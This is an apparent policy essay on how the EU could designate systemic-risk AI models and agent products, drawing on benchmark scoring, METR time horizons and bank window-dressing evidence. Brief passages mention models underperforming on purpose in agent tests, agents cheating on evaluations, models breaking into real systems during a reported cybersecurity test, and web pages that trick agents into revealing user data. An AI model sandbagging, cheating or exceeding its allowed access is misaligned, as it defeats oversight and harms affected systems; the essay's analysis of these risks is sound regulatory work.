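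The European Commission has not announced a designation under Annex XIII or a public list of systemic-risk models in its notices on enforcement. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), from early August, mentions neither, nor does *Call for participants*, a notice of 27 November about a workshop on evaluating systemic-risk models. Some anonymous websites refer to a designation decision of May 2026. The Commission's notices do not support that claim, but they do not rule out an unannounced decision.

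A lack of designations would not be surprising, since the largest models enter the class through the compute presumption and the 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The missing list of models in the class is harder to excuse, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version, but the AI Office evidently knows of some providers in the class, since it sent them extra questions. Without a list, a business that builds an agent on someone else's model may have to rely on the provider to say whether the systemic-risk duties apply.

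The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in late July 2026, did not change Articles 51 or 52. It appears not to have changed Annex XIII either. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes for businesses to prioritise, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office generally supervises an AI system, including an agent, if the same corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model would normally come under the AI Office, while national authorities would usually supervise a travel company's agent built on the same model. For ChatGPT's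 search service, the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act comes first, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

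## Can the Annex XIII criteria be measured?

Researchers have workable ways to measure a model's training compute, its general capability and the number of people who use it. Autonomy matters most for agents, but researchers have few good tests of it outside software work. Much of the groundwork is in the six studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. A pool of 15 outside experts worked on them from September 2024 to June 2025, and the views in them are the experts' own, not the Commission's.

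### Turning test results into one score

The AI Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones, which is difficult when one model leads in mathematics and another in programming. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining the scores from several benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) into one number.

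Their method is principal component analysis, a statistical technique that summarises many measurements in a few. If each model is a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The analysis finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position along that line becomes its score. The same calculation works for more than two benchmarks.

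The regulator starts with a table of results for many models, weak ones as well as strong ones. For each benchmark *i*, it works out the average result *m* and the spread *s*. The analysis then supplies a number *p* for each benchmark, which reflects how closely that benchmark follows the common line. A model with results *x* gets:

score = sum over all benchmarks of pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) ÷ sᵢ

A score of zero is average for the table. Once the regulator has fixed *p*, *m* and *s*, the formula reduces to a weighted sum that any provider can calculate. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models and obtained:

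score = 2.60A + 3.27B + 2.30C + 1.98D − 5.25

Each letter stands for a model's result on one benchmark, written as a fraction (80% is 0.8). *A* is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and *B* is GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take an expert more than half an hour. *C* is MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a mathematics test, and *D* is HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on these four benchmarks, which gives a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

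The paper uses GPT-4o's score as the threshold for high-impact capabilities, and nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o itself. It calls this choice arbitrary and says OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Only two models would have qualified if the threshold had been the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1 that is in the table. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the statistics, and the paper leaves that choice to the authority.

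The statistical method also produced nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26% for each benchmark, so a plain average would have ranked the models in much the same way. The authors recommend such a simplified version if the authority wants a method that is easy to explain. The Basel Committee chose equal weights because it lacked evidence for any others.

The common line accounts for 69% of the variation in results, and a single score mostly ignores the differences between models that make up the rest. The paper recommends that the full set of benchmarks include tests of agents and proposes two: SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes faults in real software, and MLE-bench, in which it does machine-learning engineering. The worked example includes neither, so its scores don't directly measure how well a model performs as an agent.

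The order of testing could be a bigger problem for agents. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would begin with MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, and stop if a model scored below 65%. Models that continued would need at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 before anyone ran the expensive agent tests. These percentages are illustrative, but a model trained mainly to operate software could fail MMLU-Pro and never reach the agent tests, which it is good at.

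### How stable are the scores?

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether small changes in the data would reorder the models. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
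| One benchmark removed | 0.91–0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80–0.88 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed at random | 0.81 on average |

A tau of 0.97 means that only nine of the 528 pairs of models changed order. The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, which seems right for ranking.

Designation is harder because it depends on whether a model crosses a threshold. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it over the threshold, and even the paper's smallest estimate of random error was larger than that. Under the AI Act, such a difference would decide whether Mistral had all the systemic-risk duties or none.

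The table also has errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model from Meta, has an implausible 73% on the hardest mathematics questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. A few missing results were estimated, and the paper describes the exercise as a proof of concept with known faults. But a regulator that relied on one automated run could make the same kind of mistake about a model whose provider had money at stake.

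### Benchmarks that have worn out

A benchmark stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark when the top three models score within a percentage point of the maximum. But if 3% of the answers in its key are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 97%, and the benchmark would never be dropped if the rule were applied literally. Their proposal therefore lets the regulator lower the maximum.

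In 2025 they already thought HumanEval had plausibly reached this point and MMLU-Pro might be close. MATH-level-5 has probably followed, since OpenAI's small o3-mini scored 95% on it in the study's table. SWE-bench Verified has failed for different reasons. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These benchmarks can still rule out weak models, but they cannot show which models are the most advanced.

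The paper anticipates this and recommends updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Raising the threshold would remove some older models from the class, as happens with any relative measure.

A provider might also try to keep its model below the threshold. The proposal includes several safeguards:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise a score or to lower it. Statistical analysis and whistleblowers could expose those that do.
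- The regulator specifies how to run each test, down to the number of runs.
- The regulator can keep some test questions secret.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the provider's stated method, the regulator's result counts.

These rules should work fairly well for question-and-answer tests. The paper acknowledges that it is easier to make a model underperform in agent tests, where the result also depends on its tools and instructions.

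Even an accurate capability score might not identify the dangerous models. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model below the frontier can still help with a cyberattack, and that a highly capable model is not necessarily a high-risk one. Vanschoren would add tests for specific harms, with the costly ones only for models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk fields. Looking beyond capability has some legal support, since *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act defines it. But Vanschoren acknowledges that many safety tests are narrow and that some rely on unreliable questions written by AI models.

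Benchmarks also can't be run until a model exists. The Joint Research Centre's study of compute found that, before then, training compute is the best available proxy for capability, particularly for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, because the current one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It also found that the link between compute and capability is weakening. Developers now gain a good deal of capability from extra training after the main run, and from letting a model spend longer on each answer, which does not count as training.

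### Counting the people who use a model

Two of the seven criteria concern users. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. They exclude people who only read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. They fear that counting such indirect exposure would put every internet user within reach of every major model.

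For apps and websites, they would count the registered users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. Where people can use a service without registering, the number of internet addresses would serve as a rougher substitute. The minimum should be higher than one request, to exclude people who try a model only once.

Users are harder to count when they reach a model through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model's host sees one customer account, but that customer may run an app with a million users. The paper proposes that the company behind the app report its own users. Suppose a developer has 2 million people using its chatbot and 3,000 customers on its programming interface, one of which runs a travel app with 400,000 users. The developer reports 2,003,000 users and the travel company reports 400,000, which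 the authority adds to get 2,403,000. This counts the travel company twice, as a customer and through its users, but the paper predicts that such double counting will be negligible.

The proposal needs two thresholds. A company would have to report once it served a certain number of users, probably in the thousands, which by the proposal's estimate would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards a model's systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. Nobody knows yet how many people use each model in the EU, so the proposal is to collect reports for several months before setting either number.

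Röttger and colleagues reject easier sources because downloads and news coverage measure popularity rather than use, and survey respondents often do not know which model is behind the service they use. That leaves the companies' own records, but Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand them. The user count also cannot show whether a model meets the threshold of 10,000 business users for the presumption in criterion (f), because it does not show how many businesses the users work for.

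The argument for measuring reach separately from capability is that it creates different harms. According to the paper, a widely used chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias could gradually shift what millions of people believe, even if it is far from the most capable model. This requires no malicious user and, the paper argues, is almost certainly happening already. Dangerous capabilities could cause a catastrophe, but experts disagree about how likely that is. The two kinds of harm would also need different duties, since protecting a model from theft would not reduce its political bias, though a general duty to assess and reduce risks could cover both.

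Röttger and colleagues also argue that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is plausible for chatbots that influence opinions but less convincing for agents, because a faulty update could cause agents at thousands of businesses to send the same wrong payment on one day.

Their method has other gaps when applied to agents. They deliberately exclude use in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, because they measure how many people use a model, not where it is used. They also prefer to count users rather than requests, since one user can make many requests. This avoids exaggerating a chatbot's reach but, like the DSA's user count, it misses an agent that handles many requests for few customers.

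### ESM3 and the limits of an unweighted list

With no public designation to examine, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) assessed ESM3, a model that designs proteins, against the Act's criteria in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. Users enter what they know about a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. This can help researchers develop vaccines, but Qureshi and colleagues worry that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call these judgments subjective and acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much risk in practice.

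They argue for designation based on the type of data the model handles and its state-of-the-art performance. The table lists the figures they give for other criteria.

| Criterion | ESM3 | Support for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion, depending on the version | Unclear |
| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens | Unclear |
| (c) Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 operations | Weak: about a ninth of the threshold |
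| (d) Inputs and outputs | Protein data, with state-of-the-art performance in protein design | Strong |
| (e) Autonomy and tools | Not assessed | Unknown |
| (f) and (g) Users | Not assessed | Unknown |

ESM3 probably cannot count as a systemic-risk model under the Commission's current interpretation of the Act, because such a model must first be a general-purpose model. The strongest point in favor of including it is that criterion (d) gives biological sequences as an example. In its guidelines, the Commission generally expects a general-purpose model to have used more than 10^23 operations in training and to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category.

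The Act itself does not settle whether a model that does varied tasks within one field is general enough. One of its recitals treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, as general enough. ESM3 meets that description and does several different tasks, but all of them involve proteins.

The freely downloadable version with 1.4 billion parameters, which is the paper's greatest concern, may fail the Commission's compute test as well as its language test. The paper attributes the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this version, but the usual formula (six times the parameters times the tokens) gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 for one pass through the data. The developer would have needed more than 15 passes to reach the test's threshold of 10^23. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better.

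Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 directly, which they consider the easiest short-term solution. It could also revise its non-binding guidelines. The legislature could let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Finally, the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues prefer a direct designation together with new guidelines.

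If the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, Annex XIII would give it little help in deciding whether to designate the model. An official could cite the biological data and state-of-the-art results in favour of designation, or the modest compute and lack of evidence about autonomy or users against it. The annex does not specify how many criteria a model must meet, or whether leading a specialised field is equivalent to matching the best general-purpose models. A weighted score would force the Commission to answer both questions in advance, although the Commission could easily get the weight for biological data wrong.

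The entry requirement could also exclude some agents. Most current agents run on language models, which easily meet it, but a model trained only to issue switching commands for a power grid might not, however much autonomy its operator gave it.

### Measuring autonomy

Criterion (e) covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The best-known measurement that bears on it is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

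chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance of success on a three-hour task but reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. For an agent that makes payments, the 99% figure matters more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

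According to the same page, the horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The horizon is still relevant to autonomy, since a model that fails at every long task is unlikely to work unsupervised for long. But it is evidence about competence, and autonomy in the sense that matters for obligations also depends on whether anyone approves the agent's steps.

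AI systems have repeatedly become too capable for the existing tests to measure well. The tasks used for the original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No authority could defend a threshold such as 20 hours when the measurement is this uncertain.

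In November 2026, METR introduced longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year and more than triple between the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, so a fixed threshold would soon cover almost every new model.

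The trend is also more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect all models similarly, so time horizons are better suited to comparing models than to setting a fixed legal limit.

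METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Agents do worse when the work is messier. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about an agent that negotiates with suppliers or handles insurance claims.

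The Commission could not simply adopt METR's results, because METR chooses which models to test and does not promise complete coverage. It could run similar tests itself under the enforcement powers that *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes. That would be slow by the standards of the Joint Research Centre studies. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the agent cheated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too demanding if it takes one skilled person more than three days.

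The Commission would also have to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. METR selects a scaffold and adjusts it for each model to avoid spurious failures. A legal test would need a rule for this choice, because a provider could otherwise argue that the Commission had tested a more capable agent than the one the provider sells. Using the same scaffold for every model would be fairer, but it could underestimate a model that works much better with its provider's own scaffold.

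Even a perfect test of the model would not measure how people deploy it. Vanschoren lists access to tools and human oversight among the sources of systemic risk in the draft code of practice for model providers, and both can differ from one product to the next. Two accounting firms could use the same model, with the same 27-hour horizon, to pay their clients' bills. The model's test results would be identical even if one firm reviewed every payment before it was sent and the other reviewed none. To tell the firms apart, the Commission would need records of what each agent may do and how often a person checks it. Neither METR's tests nor the Joint Research Centre's proposed user reports would supply those records.

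## How do firms respond to being measured?

Large banks shrink some of their business in December, just before supervisors take the figures for the G-SIB score, and rebuild it in January. This practice, called window dressing, has let some banks hold less capital than their usual business would require. It is harder to tell whether designation also made banks safer, because other reforms took effect in the same years. AI regulation is too new for similar studies, but the banking record suggests which measurements of AI agents a provider could easily distort.

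### Smaller in December

In the original scoring method, 10 of the 12 indicators were amounts on the last day of a bank's financial year, and they made up nearly 87% of the score. A bank heading for 232 points could therefore stay in the lowest bucket by getting down to 229 for that one day.

*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, a 2018 European Central Bank (ECB) study by Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, examined whether the rules encouraged window-dressing and whether capital-market business made it easier. One reason it might is repos, in which one firm lends another cash against securities. Most repos last a single business day (ECB, 2023), so a bank can shrink its repo business for a particular date by not renewing its repos the day before.

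A 2019 follow-up by Behn's team found that G-SIBs' scores fell by about 11 points at year-end. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied 166 EU banks, about twice as many, from late 2014 to early 2020. Official scores are calculated only once a year, so they matched the ten year-end indicators with quarterly data to estimate each bank's score in September and March. The average bank's score fell by about 5 points at year-end, but G-SIBs' scores fell by about 20, and some by more than 70.

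Garcia and colleagues estimate that up to 13 banks escaped tougher requirements in at least one year. Ten would have been in a higher bucket, and three would have joined the G-SIB list. Together the 13 banks saved about €31 billion of capital a year.

The number of banks that escaped is less certain than the December fall. The study had to assume how the sample's totals moved between year-ends. If those totals also dropped by 15% every December, 11 banks would still have escaped. The number was nine with estimated December scores in place of the official ones, and five with both changes.

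Tax rules, deposit insurance contributions and customers' year-end habits could all contribute to a fall in December, so the fall doesn't prove that banks were trying to lower their scores. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a Basel Committee working paper, dealt with this by comparing banks that had different amounts to gain from a lower score. A bank just below a bucket threshold risks a higher capital requirement if it doesn't shrink, while one far from any threshold gains little by shrinking. There is no obvious reason why taxes or customers' year-end habits should differ between the two groups.

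One study covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. It compared 15 banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a threshold with the other 55, before and after the capital surcharges began to take effect in 2016. Before 2016, both groups cut the face value of their privately negotiated derivatives by about 5% at year-end. By 2019, the cut had grown to more than 20% among the banks near a threshold but had stayed about the same among the others.

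Naylor and colleagues estimate that the G-SIB rules account for 8 percentage points of the December fall in banks' derivatives, after controlling for size, type of business, capital and country. That is roughly half of the fall, or about €30 trillion of derivatives, which is 5% of the world total. Derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's score.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The paper's printed formula gives twice the percentage fall, so a drop from 100 to 90 would count as 20%. If the calculations used that formula, the effect would be nearer €15 trillion. A note elsewhere in the paper suggests they did not, because it treats a result of −100% as a doubling of activity. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only from 2017 to 2019, and the result for repos was weak.

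Pliszka and Schlam's *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* looked at large international banks over eight years. It found that global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) cut their year-end exposures about twice as strongly as other banks, then rebuilt them about twice as strongly. This is good evidence that the rules themselves cause window dressing. Banks whose national surcharge is at least as high as their G-SIB surcharge gain nothing from a lower score, and two studies found that these banks shrink less in December, which fits the same explanation.

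Three banking trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee that its evidence of window dressing was not robust. Another industry group, the Financial Services Forum, found no clear case of systematic window dressing in US data for 2018–2023. But the surcharges began before that period, so the data cannot show whether banks behaved differently before they were introduced.

### From year-end figures to averages

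In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end amounts with averages over the year. It considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end figures, and leaned towards daily ones. The measures of payments, underwriting and trading volume would stay the same, because they are already full-year totals.

How often banks are measured matters a good deal. For example, a bank could cut its derivatives by 20% for the last ten days of December and change nothing else.

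| Basis of the indicator | Fall in the reported figure | What the bank must do to report a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end amount | 20% | Shrink once |
| Average of quarter-ends | 5% | Shrink four times a year |
| Average of month-ends | 1.7% | Shrink twelve times a year |
| Daily average | 0.5% | Stay 20% smaller all year |

A bank that stays 20% smaller all year has done what the regulator wanted. If scores were based on averages of quarter-end figures, window dressing would cost banks more but might still be worthwhile, since they already cut their repos at quarter-ends. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% at quarter-ends and by 25% at year-end.

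Evidence from banking suggests that averaging reduces window dressing. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that a move towards quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios. More recently, EU banks could calculate their leverage ratio from quarter-end positions, while banks in some other places had to use daily averages. Naylor and colleagues describe a study which found that the EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others.

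The International Banking Federation (2024) opposed daily and monthly averaging because of its cost and practical difficulty. The objection is reasonable for Level 3 assets, which are hard to value every day. But the Basel Committee warned that if only some indicators used frequent averages, banks might window dress the others.

The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 but did not publish its final amendments on the practice until 16 October 2026, alongside its consultation on the scoring method. An authority that starts with a snapshot measure because it is simple may have to keep using it for years.

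### Did designation make banks safer?

Designation raised capital requirements almost by definition. When the Committee reviewed the rules in 2018, it proposed no fundamental change. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, it held that the rules were achieving their main aim, higher capital buffers, and giving banks a reason to become less systemically important. The Financial Stability Board concluded in its 2021 evaluation of the reforms for "too big to fail" banks that they had made these banks more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits exceeded the costs, but that gaps remained.

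Neither verdict isolates the effect of being on the list, because the reforms also included resolution planning and tougher supervision. Both bodies also helped to create the rules they were judging. The higher requirements may still be too low. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Passmore and von Hafften, which suggests that the surcharges would have to rise considerably to match the risk these banks pose. In Garcia and colleagues' own data, the median capital ratio was 13.0% for EU G-SIBs and 15.5% for other banks. This gap doesn't show that the surcharge failed, since smaller banks may hold more capital for other reasons.

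Because scores are relative, they cannot show whether G-SIBs as a group became less important. The totals the Basel Committee publishes for its sample of large banks are more informative.

| Sample total at year-end | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures (€ trillion) | 66.3 | 73.0 | 85.1 | 112.3 |
| Derivatives, at face value (€ trillion) | 640 | 503 | 522 | 716 |
| Level 3 assets (€ billion) | 595 | 387 | 524 | 756 |
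| Claims on other financial firms, as a share of total exposures | 11.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

The banks did not shrink, but relative to their size they became somewhat less complex and less tied to one another for a few years, before part of that change reversed. Designation may have contributed, but the sample includes many banks that are not G-SIBs, and other reforms also discouraged derivatives. Unlike the earlier figures, those for 2024 include insurance subsidiaries. All the figures are year-end amounts, so some of the early decline may be window dressing.

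The Credit Suisse crisis of March 2023 tested the regime more directly. The bank was on the G-SIB list and reported more capital than the law required, but customers were withdrawing money so fast that it could not continue on its own. The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, backed by central-bank loans and a public guarantee, instead of using the plans for winding the bank up.

The collapse of Credit Suisse shows that a G-SIB can still fail and need public support. Capital absorbs losses, but it does not stop a run once customers have lost confidence. UBS also became larger by taking over Credit Suisse, which added to the problem that designation is meant to contain.

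The rescue of Credit Suisse is not evidence that the scoring method picked the wrong banks. A G-SIB score does not predict failure, and the authorities' reluctance to let the bank fail in the ordinary way suggests that they also expected serious damage. The rescue also does not show that the capital surcharge was useless, because with less capital the bank might have failed sooner or cost the public more. We cannot tell from one rescue how often the extra capital has prevented others.

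### What could a provider of AI agents adjust?

Banks shrink whatever they can reduce briefly and restore cheaply. AI companies might do the same with quantities that an authority could measure for AI agents, though this is an inference from how banks behave, not evidence about AI companies.

| Quantity | How a provider could lower it | Likely cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions active on one day | Postpone scheduled jobs until the next week | Low, if the jobs can wait |
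| Permissions granted by default | Change the default settings, then change them back | Low |
| Users of each product | Sell the same agent under several names | Moderate |
| Payments made in a year | Turn away business or limit the agent | High |
| Businesses that report relying on the agent | Lose customers | High |

Default permissions look especially easy to manipulate. A provider could update its agent on 20 December to ask before every payment, then reverse the change on 5 January. If the authority looked only at the settings on 31 December, the agent would appear to have little autonomy. The change would mainly annoy the provider's users, whereas a bank that cuts its derivatives for two weeks loses some business. The authority could largely remove the incentive by measuring the share of the year's payments that the agent made without approval, because two weeks of asking would barely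 change that share.

A firm can stay below a user threshold by splitting its product, even when user numbers are averaged over time. Suppose a provider divides an agent's 60 million users among three apps, each with 20 million different users. Every app then stays below a threshold of 45 million all year. Basel avoids this problem by adding up the whole banking group, and an authority could similarly add up the users of all of a company's products that run on the same model. Splitting can reduce risk, however, if the apps use separately developed models, because a fault in one would be less likely to appear in the others.

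Figures are hardest to fake when someone else also records them. If an agent pays suppliers, the customers' banks have records of the payments. Businesses could also list the agents they rely on, as financial firms already do with their technology suppliers under DORA. A provider would need the cooperation of thousands of other organisations to falsify such figures, but it controls its own session logs and how hard it tries to make a model perform well or badly in a test.

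### Is a score harder to manipulate than a threshold?

When a score combines many indicators, changing any one of them has less effect. If a bank scores 232 on every indicator, cutting its derivatives by 20% lowers its overall score by about 3 points, to 229. In a regime with a single threshold on one indicator, a 20% cut in that indicator lowers the result by 20%.

But a score also gives a firm more quantities it can reduce, and the firm will start with the one that costs least to change. Those 3 points take the bank from 232 to 229, which is in the lowest bucket, and lower its capital requirement by €5 billion if it has €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. Most of the incentive comes from the step between buckets. If the surcharge rose smoothly, by half a percentage point over 100 points of score, the same reduction would save only €150 million.

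A relative score also gives banks a reason to shrink when their rivals do, because one bank's cut in December raises the others' shares of the total. If every bank cut by the same percentage, no score would change, and the only result would be a disrupted market. With an absolute threshold, one firm's manipulation does not affect another's result.

The DSA's single threshold is harder to window dress than Basel's year-end score. A platform with 46 million monthly users would have to fall below 40 million in one month to bring its six-month average under 45 million. Closing for two weeks might not be enough, because anyone who visits once in the rest of the month still counts. A platform near the threshold has more to gain by arguing about who counts as a user, as Stripchat did when it left out about half of its visitors.

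For AI agents, the measurement period and the source of the data may therefore matter more than the number of indicators. A score built from ten snapshots supplied by the provider could be easier to manipulate than one annual total that banks or customers can confirm. Supervisory judgment can also provide some protection. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just above a bucket threshold did less window dressing than those just below it, and suggest that the banks above may expect supervisors to move them back up if their scores dip below the threshold.

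## What should be designated when the product is an AI agent, and by which indicators?

For duties that depend on autonomy, the best unit to designate is probably the agent product, meaning a model together with the tools, permissions and controls that a provider supplies with it. A rule for developers would miss agents that other companies build, a rule for models would ignore the tools, and there are too many deployments to designate one by one. The most useful indicators would measure what an agent does without approval, how much damage those actions could do, and how many organisations could not manage without it. Regulators collect very few of these figures today.

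### One model, different risks

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts. The model produces text and requests for action. The harness, also called the scaffold, determines which tools the model can use, checks its requests and carries them out. The environment is whatever those actions can change, such as a folder of files or a customer database. A model cannot damage files in the environment if it has no permission to write to them.

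Suppose a wholesaler uses the same model in two places. On its website, the model answers questions about deliveries, and a bad mistake sends a customer to the warehouse on the wrong day. In the purchasing department, the model can place orders of up to €50,000 and change suppliers' bank details. The two uses differ only in the model's tools and permissions. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in its cybersecurity tests describes a real case in which a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated exercises to the internet, and the company's models broke into real systems.

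The table compares four possible units.

| Unit | What the responsible party controls | What data it holds | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, security, release decisions | Spending, revenue, internal use of its models | Agents that other companies build on its models |
| Model | Capabilities and built-in safeguards | Training compute, test results | Tools, permissions, teams of small models |
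| Agent product | Tools, default permissions, approval settings | Logs of the agent's actions | Customers' own changes, agents that companies build only for themselves |
| Deployment | Actual permissions, human review | What the business relies on the agent to do | A fault shared by thousands of small deployments |

### The case for regulating developers

A law can impose duties on a company because of the kind of company it is, regardless of what it sells. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this approach for the five to ten American firms that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative, and they suggest compute spending as an alternative measure.

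They think training compute is a poor trigger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more time to think, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini could beat many leading models at programming, but it almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed that year.

Some risks also do not come from any single model. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. It could own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Or a spy could steal a training method without accessing a model. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover all these cases, and nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

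Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and American law often regulates financial companies themselves. The comparison with banks suits agents well. An agent that browses the web can open a page written to trick it into revealing its user's data, and its provider has to keep watching for new tricks after the sale.

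Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, but maintain that the leading firms would still need rules of their own.

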